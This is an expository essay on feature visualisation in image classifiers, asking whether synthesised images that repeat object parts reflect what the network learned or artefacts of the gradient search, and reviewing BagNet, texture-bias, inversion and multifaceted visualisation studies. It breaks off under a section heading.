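# Global coherence in feature visualisation: why synthesised images repeat a part instead of showing a whole object

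## How feature visualisation works and what goes wrong in the bell pepper image

Feature visualisation, also called activation maximisation, is a method for studying a trained neural network. Researchers synthesise an image that makes one chosen part of the network respond strongly, then look at the image for clues to what that part detects. They have mainly used the method on image classifiers, where an image synthesised for an object class often shows many pieces of the object scattered across the frame instead of the whole object. The pieces might reflect what the network has learned, or they might be a by-product of how the method builds the image. The two explanations imply quite different views of how these networks recognise objects.

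### Units, receptive fields and class scores

An image classifier takes an image as a grid of numbers and outputs one number for each of its categories. Much of the early work on feature visualisation used AlexNet, a network from 2012, or close copies of it such as CaffeNet. CaffeNet was trained on 1.3 million photographs from ImageNet, a labelled collection whose 1,000 classes include "ostrich", "beacon" and "bell pepper".

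Such a network consists of layers of units. Each unit computes a single number, its activation, from the activations in the layer below. Training gradually adjusts the weights in that calculation until the network labels most of the photographs correctly. The first layers are convolutional, which means they apply the same small filters at every position, so a filter that responds to a curved green edge will respond to it anywhere in the image.

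A unit's receptive field is the region of the image that can affect it. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, list the sizes for an AlexNet copy with an input 227 pixels wide: 11 pixels across in the first convolutional layer, 51 in the second, 99 in the third and 163 in the fifth. In the last three layers, which are fully connected, the field covers the whole image. The units that produce the final answer can therefore, in principle, respond to the layout of an entire object. They may not do so in practice, and Mahendran and Vedaldi also found that the region that actually affects a unit is sometimes much smaller than its theoretical receptive field.

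The last layer has one unit per class. The activation of the unit for class $c$ is the class score, or logit, $S_c$. A final step called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$P_c = \frac{\exp S_c}{\sum_k \exp S_k}$$

Feature visualisation usually maximises a class's score rather than its probability. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) explained that a search can raise the probability $P_c$ by lowering the scores of other classes, without making the image more typical of class $c$. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) also got better-looking images from the score than from the probability, though they acknowledged that the reason may simply be that softmax is harder to optimise through.

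### The search

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues introduced activation maximisation in 2009, and Simonyan and colleagues brought it to ImageNet classifiers four years later. In the notation of a later survey by Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, the aim is to find

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \,\bigl(a(x) - R(x)\bigr)$$

where $x$ is an image, $a(x)$ is the activation of the chosen unit and $R(x)$ is a penalty on images that look unnatural in some specified way. Simonyan and colleagues used the class score for $a$ and, for $R$, a constant times the sum of the squared pixel values.

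No formula gives the best image directly, so the search goes step by step. It starts from random noise (Simonyan and colleagues started from a uniform image of zeros) and repeats the update

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon_1 \frac{\partial a(x_t)}{\partial x_t} - \epsilon_2 \frac{\partial R(x_t)}{\partial x_t}$$

The first derivative is the gradient of the activation with respect to the pixels. An input to CaffeNet has 227 × 227 pixels with three colour values each, so the gradient has 154,587 entries, and each entry gives the change in the activation if that value rose slightly. The update moves every value a little in the direction that raises the activation, then a little in the direction that lowers the penalty. The constants $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$ set the sizes of the two moves. The same calculation is used to train the network, except that here the weights stay fixed and the image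 changes instead.

The gradient describes only the effect of small changes to the current image, so the search finds a high-scoring image near its path, which may not be the best one. The update rule also doesn't require a change in the upper left corner to fit with a change in the lower right. Only the network's score or the penalty can push the two to fit.

### Noise, and the priors that suppress it

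Without a penalty, the search usually fails in a more basic way. When Nguyen and colleagues maximise CaffeNet's bell pepper unit with no constraint, the network classifies the result as a bell pepper, but a person sees only fine-grained coloured noise.

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014), the same three researchers had used an evolutionary algorithm, which mutates images at random and keeps the ones that score best, to produce images resembling television static. A copy of AlexNet assigned these images to ordinary ImageNet classes, with confidence of 99% or more for 45 of the 1,000 classes.

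This happens partly because natural photographs make up a minute share of all possible grids of pixel values, and training settles how the network responds to photographs but leaves its responses to everything else largely open. The architecture also contributes. Olah and colleagues point to layers that skip positions or pool neighbouring ones, because each such layer imprints a checkerboard pattern on the gradient as it passes back to the pixels. They add that nobody fully understands the effect. *Probing the Probes* (2025), a paper on directions in activation space that stand for concepts, still reports high-frequency artefacts from plain optimisation and uses the same remedy as Olah and colleagues, which is to apply random transformations to the image between steps.

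To get a readable picture, the researcher has to steer the search towards natural-looking images. Anything that does this is called an image prior, and a prior applied as a penalty or as an operation at each step of the search is called a regulariser. Four regularisers recur in the literature.

Mahendran and Vedaldi's pixel-intensity norm sums the sixth power of each pixel's distance from the mean, so it penalises moderate values lightly and very bright or dark ones heavily.

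Total variation penalises differences between neighbouring pixels, which discourages speckle and favours smooth patches. For an image with value $x_{i,j}$ at row $i$ and column $j$ it is

$$R_{TV}(x) = \sum_{i,j} \Bigl( (x_{i,j+1} - x_{i,j})^2 + (x_{i+1,j} - x_{i,j})^2 \Bigr)^{\beta/2}$$

where $\beta = 1$ gives the standard version and a larger $\beta$ punishes sharp jumps more heavily.

At every step, Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings. This removes fine noise, but also some legitimate edges.

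Jitter shifts the image by a few random pixels before each step, so only patterns that survive a small shift can build up. In practice, this makes the image crisper.

These devices do make images easier to read, and there is some evidence for this beyond the researchers' own impressions. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2015), in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, showed 13 people pairs of synthesised images and asked which image's content was easier to understand. At every layer tested, people preferred at least a little regularisation to none, and for the deepest layers they preferred a lot. The study was small, and its images came from inversion, a related technique that reconstructs a photograph from the activations it produces. Participants also judged only legibility, and a legible image may not accurately show what the unit responds to. Offert (2017),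 in *"I know it when I see it"*, calls regularisation a "pre-interpretation" because the prior has already recast the unit's preference in terms of natural pictures before anyone looks at the image.

### What the regularisers leave behind

Each of the four regularisers works on a small scale. The intensity norm applies to individual pixels and total variation to adjacent ones. Blur, at the usual radius, mixes a small neighbourhood, and jitter shifts the whole image without rearranging it. None of them compares distant regions of the image or contains information about whole objects, such as how many heads an ostrich has. Nguyen and colleagues therefore class them as "local statistics" in the 2019 survey. An image can satisfy all four and still have well-drawn parts arranged in a way that makes no sense.

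Researchers saw this from the start. Simonyan and colleagues remarked that different aspects of a class appeared together in single images among their first class visualisations. They did not treat this as a fault, but later readers noticed repeated parts in the same pictures, including the ears of a fox. A year later Mahendran and Vedaldi inverted the last layers of their network for a photograph of a flamingo and got "multiple copies of the object/parts at different positions and scales". Inversion tries to match the activations that the photograph produced, rather than push a score as high as it will go, and the scattered version produced nearly the same activations as the photograph. The final layers must therefore tolerate a good deal of variation in the number and position of the things they respond to. It is harder to tell from this example how much they tolerate a bird being broken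 into parts, since "object/parts" covers both whole flamingos and bits of them.

In their 2015 paper the same two authors ran activation maximisation on classes such as "black swan", "goose" and "tree frog". They could easily pick out parts of the animal, and sometimes a whole animal, but called the images "fragmented and scrambled". They thought this happened because the network's representations are highly invariant to pose and to objects being partly hidden.

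Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, compared the regularisers side by side on CaffeNet. Jitter sharpened the images but did not reduce the repetition. Total variation alone gave results as good as total variation with jitter, and the fragments remained in both. They describe ostrich heads without bodies and eyes without faces. For "beacon", a typical training photograph shows a single lighthouse, while the synthesised images contained many lighthouses or patches of lighthouse. These are visual judgements on a limited set of classes, and nobody in this early work counted fragments. But the pattern recurs across several research groups and regularisers, so one badly tuned penalty is unlikely to be the cause.

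### The bell pepper question

In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues use the bell pepper to illustrate a general problem. An image optimised to maximise CaffeNet's bell pepper score, with the usual regularisers, may contain several scattered segments of glossy green pepper instead of the single pepper one would expect. They ask whether the network learned the whole pepper or only the local parts that distinguish peppers from other classes.

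The survey offers two explanations for the repeated parts and does not choose between them. One is that the network has learned local features, such as shiny green skin, because they help it tell classes apart. The other is that the search is at fault, because it changes individual pixels, has no easy way to keep the whole image coherent, and can raise the activation by adding more local features.

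Before weighing the two, it helps to be strict about what needs explaining, because several different things can look like a failed bell pepper.

Without a prior, the search produces noise, an image in which no one can recognise anything. Regularisers largely prevent this, but they still leave repeated fragments, which are recognisable pieces that do not join into an object, such as patches of pepper skin with no closed outline or a head without a body. The survey confuses the two problems by describing the patterns in its regularised pepper images as "high-frequency", the usual word for noise. Checkerboards in the gradient may help explain speckle, but they do not explain why an image contains four well-drawn ostrich heads.

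An image with several whole objects may not be a failure. ImageNet's bell pepper photographs show peppers alone and in groups, whole and cut open, on the plant and on the chopping board, so a synthesised image of five complete peppers would match many of them. This makes the bell pepper a slightly awkward example of the problem, because whether each pepper is complete matters more than how many there are. The "beacon" class is a clearer test because lighthouses rarely appear in groups, so even a row of intact ones would differ from what the network saw in training.

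If the repetition comes from the search, we can't conclude from the scattered pepper skin that the network has no notion of a whole pepper. The image shows that scattered fragments are enough for a high score, but not that their arrangement is irrelevant. A whole pepper made of the same parts might score as high or higher, in a region of image space that pixel-by-pixel steps from noise seldom reach. The same problem would undermine an inference Nguyen and colleagues made in 2014, when they took repeated elements in high-scoring images as a sign that networks learn low- and middle-level features and miss the global structure of objects.

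The mistake would also affect practical judgements. An engineer might expect the classifier to ignore shape when it does not, or might conclude that a new network represents objects better when the only change was a stronger regulariser. Nguyen and colleagues found in 2016 that biasing the optimisation towards the centre of the frame, or starting from an average of real photographs, makes the images more coherent without changing the network.

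## The view that the network has learned only local parts

In their 2014 paper on fooling images, Nguyen and colleagues took repeated fragments as evidence of what a classifier has learned. On this view, the search worked correctly when it covered the frame with pepper skin, because training had not required the network to learn the whole pepper.

### What training rewards

During training, the network receives a photograph with one correct label and pays a penalty that depends on the probability $P_c$ it gives to that label. The usual penalty is $-\log P_c$. With the softmax formula given earlier, the slope of the penalty with respect to the class score is

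$$\frac{\partial(-\log P_c)}{\partial S_c} = P_c - 1$$

The slope shrinks towards zero as $P_c$ approaches 1. A network that spreads its probability evenly over 1,000 classes starts with a slope of −0.999. Suppose it then learns that glossy green skin means "bell pepper", and this cue alone raises $P_c$ to 0.99 on a typical photograph. The slope is now −0.01, so the photograph provides about a hundredth of the original training signal for learning anything more, such as the outline or the stalk. ImageNet also has no class for peppers in pieces, so training never penalises the network for giving them a high score.

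Nguyen and colleagues make a related point in terms of probability. An ImageNet classifier is a discriminative model, which estimates $p(y \mid x)$, the probability of a label $y$ given an image $x$. A generative model would also estimate $p(x)$, the probability of the image itself, and could use it to discount a confident label on a picture unlike any photograph. Because a classifier doesn't estimate $p(x)$, an image can score highly if it contains the features that distinguish a class from others, even if it lacks most of the other features of a typical member.

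### Evolved images and the copy-removal test

The static-like images described earlier came from mutating pixel values directly. For a second set, Nguyen and colleagues evolved small networks that draw pictures, called compositional pattern-producing networks (CPPNs). A CPPN takes a pixel's coordinates, passes them through a chain of simple functions and returns a colour. A sine function in the chain makes a pattern repeat across the frame, and a Gaussian makes it symmetrical.

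The algorithm kept the best image so far for each of the 1,000 classes. At each step it picked one of these images at random, mutated it and ran the result through a copy of AlexNet. If the mutated image scored higher than the current best for any class, it replaced it. After 5,000 generations the median confidence across classes was 88.11%, compared with 21.59% for the pixel-based images after 20,000. People would rarely guess an image's label, but they can often see the connection once they know it. The "baseball" image has red stitching on white, and the "remote control" image has a grid of buttons.

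These patterns are partly shared between networks. Nguyen and colleagues took images evolved on one network and tested them on a second with the same design but a different random start. The second network gave 64% of them the same top label, although only 6% got more than 99% confidence from both. Between AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which have different designs, agreement was 20.7% in one direction and 17.3% in the other. Random guessing among 1,000 labels would give about 0.1%, so the images probably contain features that several networks learned from the same photographs.

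The researchers also tried to remove the weakness by training. They added 9,000 evolved images to the training set as a 1,001st class, trained a new network and ran the evolution again. Median confidence fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. But when they gave the new network 70 recognisable pictures that people had bred with CPPNs, it put 45 of them in the new class. It had apparently learned the general look of CPPN images, which was enough to separate them from photographs. This fits the argument about training quite well, because the network learned an easy distinguishing cue and didn't need to learn more about what whole objects look like.

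Many of the evolved images repeat one motif many times. This could be because CPPNs tend to produce regular patterns. To test whether the repetition also raised the network's confidence, the researchers removed some of the copies by hand and measured the confidence again. It dropped in many images, though they describe the drop as small.

It is hard to know what to make of a small drop, because confidence is a poor measure of evidence near its ceiling. The lead of class $c$ over all the other classes combined is

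$$S_c - \log \sum_{k \neq c} \exp S_k = \log \frac{P_c}{1-P_c}$$

The lead is 9.2 at 99.99% confidence and 4.6 at 99%, so removing copies could halve the lead while lowering confidence by only about one percentage point. Still, an image whose confidence stays close to 100% with fewer copies did not need all of them to be given its label.

Nguyen and colleagues took the drop as further evidence that networks miss the global structure of objects. They reasoned that a network that had properly learned this structure should give lower confidence to images that repeat parts in ways rarely seen in nature, such as many pairs of fox ears.

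This inference goes beyond what the experiment shows. ImageNet presumably contains no photographs with dozens of fox ears, so training did not penalise high scores for such images. A network could respond to the layout of a whole fox and still score an image slightly higher for each extra ear. The researchers' distinction between discriminative and generative models suggests this too, because any classifier that does not estimate $p(x)$ may not lower its score for an improbable image, whatever it has learned about foxes.

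### A classifier that cannot use arrangement

Brendel and Bethge (2019) provided better evidence for the view in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*. They built a classifier that cannot use the arrangement of parts and measured how well it performed.

BagNets are modified versions of ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer convolutional network. They replace most of its 3 × 3 filters with 1 × 1 filters, which take in only one position at a time and so don't enlarge the receptive field. In BagNet-9, BagNet-17 and BagNet-33, each feature depends on a region at most 9, 17 or 33 pixels across, respectively. The input is 224 pixels wide, so even the largest patch covers only about 2% of the image.

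A BagNet computes 2,048 features for each image patch, and a linear classifier turns them into a score for every class. The class score for the whole image is the average of the patch scores. An average doesn't depend on the order of its inputs, so the network has no information about which patches were next to each other. Brendel and Bethge point out that five unconnected wheels would give such a model more evidence for a bicycle than an ordinary photograph of a bicycle.

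The design revives the "bag-of-features" approach used before deep learning, in which programs classified images by counting small visual elements and ignoring their positions. The best of these programs reached about 75% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, meaning that the correct class was among the five highest-scoring classes for about 75% of images. BagNet-17 reached 80.5%, about the level of AlexNet, and BagNet-33 reached 87.6%.

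Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) report slightly lower figures for the same designs in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, and also include an unrestricted ResNet-50. They trained and tested all four networks on Stylized-ImageNet too, a version of ImageNet in which the style of a randomly chosen painting replaces each photograph's texture. This mostly preserves the large shapes, but the local texture no longer helps to identify the object.

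| Network | Widest region behind one feature | Top-5 accuracy, ImageNet | Top-5 accuracy, Stylized-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-9 | 9 pixels | 70.0% | 10.0% |
| BagNet-17 | 17 pixels | 80.3% | 29.3% |
| BagNet-33 | 33 pixels | 86.4% | 48.9% |
| ResNet-50 | whole image | 92.9% | 79.0% |

BagNet-33 comes within 6.5 percentage points of ResNet-50 on ordinary photographs but trails it by 30 points on stylised ones. The ResNet-50 design can evidently learn to use larger structures when the task requires it, and ordinary ImageNet requires it much less. A ResNet-50 trained on the ordinary photographs scored only 16.4% on the stylised ones. This would be expected if it had relied on texture, but networks also tend to do badly on any kind of image that was not in their training data.

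Each patch has its own score, so Brendel and Bethge could see exactly which patches produced a decision. BagNets often recognise the tench, a large fish, by fingers against a greenish background, because anglers hold the fish up for the camera. They recognise flamingos by their beaks and so confuse them with storks. BagNet-33 classified one photograph of a cleaver as a Granny Smith apple because of the green edges of some cucumber pieces. VGG-16, an ordinary convolutional network with 16 layers, also misclassified that photograph.

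BagNet-33 classifies images nearly as well by counting the patches that look like a class, such as pepper, as by using the strength of each patch's response. Replacing every patch score with a one or a zero, depending on whether it passed a threshold, lowered accuracy by only 3 to 4% at the best thresholds.

A BagNet, by construction, learns only local parts. If a search filled an image with copies of the most pepper-like patch, the image would fairly represent what the network uses. Whether the same is true of an ordinary network depends on how closely it resembles a BagNet.

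### How closely ordinary networks resemble it

Brendel and Bethge found that the class scores of VGG-16 had a correlation of 0.70 with those of BagNet-9, 0.79 with those of BagNet-17 and 0.88 with those of BagNet-33. Because two networks can reach the same answers in different ways, Brendel and Bethge also tested which parts of the image each network relies on. They used BagNet-17 to find the 100 most important patches of 8 × 8 pixels, about 13% of the image, and masked them before running the image through other networks. The average probability of the leading class fell to 0.15 in VGG-16 and to 0.37 in ResNet-152, which is much deeper. In each of the four networks tested, masking the patches chosen by BagNet-17 lowered this probability more than masking those chosen by any of four methods that analyse the network directly.

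Another comparison scrambles the image itself. Cutting a photograph into tiles and shuffling them creates false edges and breaks up features that straddle the cuts, so Brendel and Bethge used a method that Gatys, Ecker and Bethge introduced in *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2015). It reduces a photograph to a description of its texture and then builds a new image to fit that description. Let $F^l_{ik}$ be the activation of filter $i$ at position $k$ in layer $l$ of a VGG network. The description consists of the sums

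$$G^l_{ij} = \sum_k F^l_{ik} F^l_{jk}$$

for every pair of filters in the chosen layers. A sum is large if filters $i$ and $j$ respond strongly at the same places, but adding over all positions removes any record of where those places were. The method then starts from white noise and changes the pixels by gradient descent until the new image has nearly the same sums as the photograph. This is much like feature visualisation, except that the target is a set of sums rather than the highest possible activation. The resulting image has a similar mix of local features to the photograph, but the large-scale layout is gone.

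VGG can still classify many of these images correctly, a finding that Geirhos and colleagues attribute to Gatys, Ecker and Bethge's *Texture and art with deep neural networks* (2017). Brendel and Bethge report that VGG-16 scored 90.1% on the clean images and 79.4% on the texturised ones, which people find much harder to recognise. In related work from 2015, Gatys and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the sums alone. According to Geirhos and colleagues, it was almost as accurate as the original network.

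Geirhos and colleagues summarised these results as the "texture hypothesis", which holds that texture matters more than global shape when convolutional networks recognise objects. They contrasted it with the "shape hypothesis", the common account in which a network combines edges into parts and parts into whole objects. If the texture hypothesis is right, the bell pepper image is unsurprising.

Geirhos and colleagues use "texture" more broadly than in everyday speech, for any region whose statistics are the same throughout. By that definition, a picture filled with bottles is a bottle texture. The deeper layers of a VGG network respond to fairly large regions, so a texture description taken from them can preserve sizeable pieces of an object. VGG's success on texturised images shows that it can recognise an object whose pieces are in the wrong places, but those pieces may be larger than a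 patch of skin.

### Enough for the task, but perhaps not all the network uses

BagNets show that local cues are enough for high accuracy on ImageNet, but an ordinary network may use other cues as well. The argument from training makes it plausible that the network would learn only the easy cues, but the pressure to learn more disappears only on photographs where those cues already work. By Geirhos and colleagues' figures, BagNet-33 misses the correct class on 13.6% of images and ResNet-50 on 7.1%. Information beyond the 33-pixel patches must account for the difference. It could be the arrangement of parts, although larger textures or background scenery might also contribute. VGG-16 also did worse without the layout, with an error rate on the texturised images about double its rate on the clean ones.

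Brendel and Bethge themselves found that the resemblance weakens in better networks. They masked patches of an image separately and then together. If the parts of an image contribute independently, as they do in a BagNet, the changes in the class score from masking each patch should add up to the change from masking them all at once. In VGG-16 they nearly did for parts more than 30 pixels apart, but deeper and more accurate networks showed stronger interactions between parts. The texture method doesn't work with ResNets or with DenseNets, another family of deep networks, and at the time nobody fully understood why. Brendel and Bethge therefore claim only that many ImageNet networks follow "at least in part" a bag-of-features strategy.

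These experiments all used networks that are now old. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) tested 86 models on pairs of objects built from the same patches. BagNets stayed near chance, while the best newer models, trained without labels or on images paired with text, came close to human performance.

Nguyen and colleagues, who made the fooling images, had changed their minds long before that. By 2016 they were arguing that classifiers trained only to tell classes apart also learn "more holistic information" about what typical examples look like, and they were treating the repeated fragments as a flaw in the search.

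## The view that the network knows whole objects and the search hides them

The argument for blaming the search is that each step takes little into account and the search has no plan for the whole picture. It could therefore fill the frame with fragments even if the network would give a whole object a higher score.

### Why fragments are easy for the search and whole objects are hard

Suppose the search is maximising the ostrich score and has half drawn one head at the upper left of the frame and another in the middle. A coherent picture would keep the first head and use the middle for its neck and body. The search would have to erase the second head to make room, and the score would fall until enough of the body had appeared to compensate. Gradient ascent changes the image in the direction that raises the score, so it finishes the second head instead.

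In their 2016 paper, Nguyen and colleagues point out that each step both strengthens the ostriches already in the image and starts new fragments elsewhere. The gradient combines both kinds of change in one list of pixel changes, so the search can't make the first kind without the second.

Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015) had already noticed in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* that this also changes the background. Even when part of the image shows the object well, the gradient at the remaining pixels is rarely zero, so they drift towards some pattern that raises the score a little.

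Yosinski and colleagues also suggested why the gradient might favour fine detail over large shapes. In the first layer of the networks they examined, the five filters for the broadest edges had an average activation of 90, while the five for the finest edges averaged 5.4. A unit in the next layer that uses both needs larger weights on the weaker signals. The gradient passes back through the same weights, so it is larger for fine detail than for broad shapes. They thought the search might overrepresent rare features of higher layers in a similar way, but all this was only a tentative hypothesis.

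These mechanisms would produce fragments whether or not the network had learned whole objects, so the view also needs evidence that the network has learned them.

### Large structures from weak priors

In 2015, the usual explanation for unrealistic images was that a network trained to tell classes apart learns to recognise a jaguar by its spots and ignores its four legs. Yosinski and colleagues proposed another explanation, which is easiest to see from Bayes' rule. The probability of an image $x$ given a label $y$ is

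$$p(x \mid y) \propto p(y \mid x)\, p(x)$$

The classifier supplies $p(y \mid x)$, and the image prior stands in for $p(x)$. Either one could make the resulting images look wrong. Researchers had blamed the classifier, but their priors may have been too weak.

To try stronger ones, they took a near copy of AlexNet and combined Gaussian blur with three other operations. One shrinks all pixel values slightly, another blanks out faint pixels, and the third blanks out pixels that contribute little to the score. They tried 300 random combinations of settings and kept four. Some of the resulting beetle images had structure spanning more than 100 pixels, in a frame 227 pixels wide.

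The regularisers can't easily account for a beetle of that size. The setting that Yosinski and colleagues liked best applies a blur of width one pixel every four steps. The combined width of repeated blurs grows with the square root of their number, so 100 of them are equivalent to a single blur of width 10. Blurring also contains no information about beetles, so the structure presumably came from the network. Yosinski and colleagues concluded that the network's parameters encode "not only the jaguar's spots, but to some extent also its four legs".

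This is good evidence that the network has learned more than small patches of texture, but weaker evidence that the class score depends on the layout of a whole object. A unit in AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer has a receptive field large enough to cover an entire 100-pixel beetle, so the later layers could treat the beetle as another local part. The researchers also selected the published images for being easy to interpret, so it is hard to know how often a run produced an intact beetle.

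### Layout that a layer retains and layout that the class score uses

Inversion, which reconstructs a photograph from its activations in one layer, is a more direct way to find out what a network records about layout. In 2014, Mahendran and Vedaldi found that inversion recovers the original photograph from any of the convolutional layers, though with more blur from the deeper ones. From the fully connected layers, it recovers parts that are similar but not identical to those in the photograph.

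The convolutional results show that layout information survives at least to the fifth layer. They also count against the simplest version of the search explanation, because a pixel-by-pixel search from noise produced a coherent picture.

However, the search had much more information to work with than in feature visualisation, where a class score gives only one number for the whole image. The fifth layer of an AlexNet-style network has 256 filters at each of 13 × 13 positions, or 43,264 activations, and each activation belongs to a particular region of the image. The search could therefore match each region to its own target without having to work out a layout.

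In their 2015 paper, Mahendran and Vedaldi repeated the inversions on a deeper VGG network. A spoonbill recovered from a late convolutional layer was still one bird, with its legs in slightly different positions from run to run. Inverting fc7, the second of the three fully connected layers, produced several copies of the bird or its parts. They concluded that the deepest layers treat the original photograph and "a number of scrambled parts" as equivalent.

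Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, recovered more from the deep layers by training a second network to turn activations back into images. It could reconstruct the colours and rough contours of a photograph even from the predicted class probabilities. Some of those contours may have come from the second network's own training. If most photographs of flamingos show an upright bird near the centre, the second network can learn to draw one there whether or not the activations encode its position. Mahendran and Vedaldi similarly warn that a network trained to invert activations may return an average of the many images that fit them.

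Even if a deep layer does contain the layout, the class score may not use it. The score for class $c$ is a weighted sum of the 4,096 activations in fc7, which form a vector $h$:

$$S_c = w_c \cdot h + b_c$$

The weights $w_c$ and the constant $b_c$ are fixed after training, so if rearranging the parts of an ostrich changes $h$ by $\delta$, the score changes by $w_c \cdot \delta$. $h$ can change in 4,095 independent directions without affecting $S_c$. If the layout affects $h$ only in those directions, another network could learn to recover it from fc7 even though the ostrich score does not depend on it. Similarly, a thousand class probabilities together can reveal a contour that no single one depends on.

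The opposite inference is safer, because two images that produce the same activations in fc7 must receive the same class scores. Layout that fc7 has lost therefore can't affect the score. The scrambled inversions come fairly close to matching the original activations. At the settings that Mahendran and Vedaldi preferred in 2014, the average error for the layer of class scores was 8.5% of the typical distance between two photographs. That error is a total over 1,000 scores, so the "flamingo" score could still differ noticeably between an intact bird and a scrambled one. The network may well score the intact bird higher, but its scores for the two are quite similar overall.

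### One image for each kind of pepper

Nguyen and colleagues proposed a more specific reason for the incoherent images. The bell pepper unit has to respond to peppers of different colours, both whole and cut open. The class score does not determine which of these kinds of image, or facets, appears. The finished image may therefore mix fragments of several facets, with green skin in one region and the inside of a red pepper in another.

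To draw one facet at a time, they developed multifaceted feature visualisation. They tested it on CaffeNet, following the same steps for each class:

1. Run the roughly 1,300 training photographs of the class through the network and record the fc7 activations for each. This gives every photograph a code of 4,096 numbers.
2. Reduce each code to 50 numbers with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the combinations of the original numbers that vary most between photographs.
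3. Place the photographs on a two-dimensional map with t-SNE, a method that puts items with similar codes close together.
4. Divide the map into 10 clusters with k-means, which assigns each photograph to the nearest of 10 centres and adjusts the centres until the groups settle.
5. For each cluster, take the 15 photographs nearest the centre and average them pixel by pixel.
6. Run activation maximisation with total variation and jitter, but start from this average instead of random noise.

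The method changes only the starting image and keeps the usual network, class score and regularisers. For "bell pepper", it produced a single red pepper on a white background, a group of red peppers, yellow peppers, green peppers on the plant and others on a chopping board. For "grocery store", it produced rows of fruit, a scene with a cashier and a shopfront seen from the car park. The colours look much more natural than in earlier work, and the objects are more often complete.

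Nguyen and colleagues took these results as support for the facet-mixing hypothesis. They also concluded more broadly that networks trained on labelled photographs learn "the global structure, details, and context of objects". They cited Mahendran and Vedaldi (2015) as further support, which is surprising given its conclusion about scrambled parts.

Facet mixing plausibly explains a picture that combines red and green peppers, or cut and whole ones. It is a much weaker explanation for the same fragment appearing many times. An image with several ostrich heads repeats one facet, and no obvious facet of the beacon class could produce a crowd of lighthouses.

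If the noise in each region helps decide which facet develops there, the hypothesis also implies that different starting noise should produce different mixtures. In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues report that runs from different random images often end with similar results, although two mixtures could look similar and still differ in their details.

If mixing facets causes the fragments, starting from a single facet, as this method does, should largely remove them. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the repetition remained, "though to a lesser degree", including in their beacon image, so mixing can explain only part of the problem.

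The size of that part is uncertain because they judged the images by eye, a method they call subjective. They chose the classes for their main comparison from those in earlier papers, which limits the scope for cherry-picking. They also used only one network, of a 2012 design, whose top five predictions missed the correct class for 20.1% of images.

### What the starting image contributes

It is also unclear how much the improvement reveals about the network. An average of 15 similar photographs already contains a rough layout, such as sky above grass or a pale object on a dark surface, so the search starts with information that local regularisers do not provide.

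Nguyen and colleagues suggest that this is why the method works. In their "milk can" example, a search from noise with a regulariser that favours the centre of the frame produced a single can with no setting. When the same search started from a photographic average with a blurry brown surface, it produced a can on a table. The network turned the blur into a table, but the surface and its position came from the photographs. The image is therefore poor evidence that the network has learned the context of milk cans.

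Some of the grocery store images suggest that the starting image had an even stronger influence. The network's top label was "custard apple" for one and "fig" for another, with "grocery store" second. Although the search was maximising the grocery store score, it stayed so close to the fruit it started from that another class scored higher.

In other runs, the search moved far from the average. The cheeseburger and the milk can both came out smaller than their outlines in the starting images, so the search did more than sharpen those outlines. Nguyen and colleagues also clustered the validation photographs that most strongly activated the ostrich unit. Only about 50 of the 50,000 validation photographs show ostriches, so some clusters consisted mainly of other animals. When the search started from an average of other birds, or from a cluster of mostly wild dogs, cows and giraffes, it still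 produced ostriches.

This is probably the paper's best evidence that the network supplies some of the object's form, because there was no ostrich to recover. But a blurry animal in open country may be a useful layout for an ostrich, and an ostrich can be recognisable without having all its parts in the right places.

A further experiment used blends of two photographs, $x_A$ and $x_B$, chosen from different clusters of the same class. The starting images were

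$$x_0 = (1-\alpha)\,x_A + \alpha\,x_B$$

with eight blends between the two originals, which also served as starting images themselves. If each region of the frame chose its facet independently, a blend of two facets should lead to a patchwork. In the ostrich series, the search usually settled on one facet or the other, either large heads against a blue sky or distant birds on a grassy plain. It kept the colours and general theme of that facet but changed details such as the number of birds.

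This suggests that regions of the frame can influence one another through the network, at least once the starting image gives them a common direction. But the influence might not involve the shape of an ostrich. A network that had learned to associate ostrich heads with blue sky would also make the whole frame more consistent in theme.

In the pepper series, the search started from photographs of stuffed and cut-open peppers and seemed to end with a whole pepper in inconsistent colours. This appears to be what the view predicts, since the search moved towards a whole object from a start that was not one. Nguyen and colleagues consider several explanations. The facets share features such as shiny skin, and a weak starting image may not keep the search on the stuffed facet. The network may never have learned to associate stuffing with peppers. The search may also reach whole peppers from a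 larger range of starting images because they are more common in training. Only the last explanation gives whole peppers a special place in what the network learned.

The fishing reel series gives the view less support. One of the original photographs showed a fish on grass. While maximising the score for "fishing reel", the search added more fish to the picture and no reels. The network had learned that fish often accompany reels, so adding fish raised the score.

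Something similar happened when the search started from a single real photograph of the ostrich class. Nguyen and colleagues report that it completely redrew the main subject and produced more than one ostrich in both of the runs they describe. This suggests that the difficulty is not only that a search from noise rarely reaches a whole ostrich, since a search that starts from a photograph of one should only need to exaggerate the bird already in the picture.

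The result comes from only two runs. The extra birds were apparently recognisable ostriches, not loose heads, so it concerns the number of objects more than their completeness. It also doesn't show that several ostriches score higher than the best possible image of one, because an ordinary photograph scores far below the maximum and the search could improve on it in many ways. But the search added birds even when it started from a coherent scene, so the difficulty of assembling such a scene from noise can't be the only cause.

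## Why adding another copy of a part raises the score

The search may have added more ostriches to photographs that already showed one partly because of how networks compute the class score. Many add up evidence from every position in the image, so a second copy of a part raises the score about as much as the first.

### The class score as an average over positions

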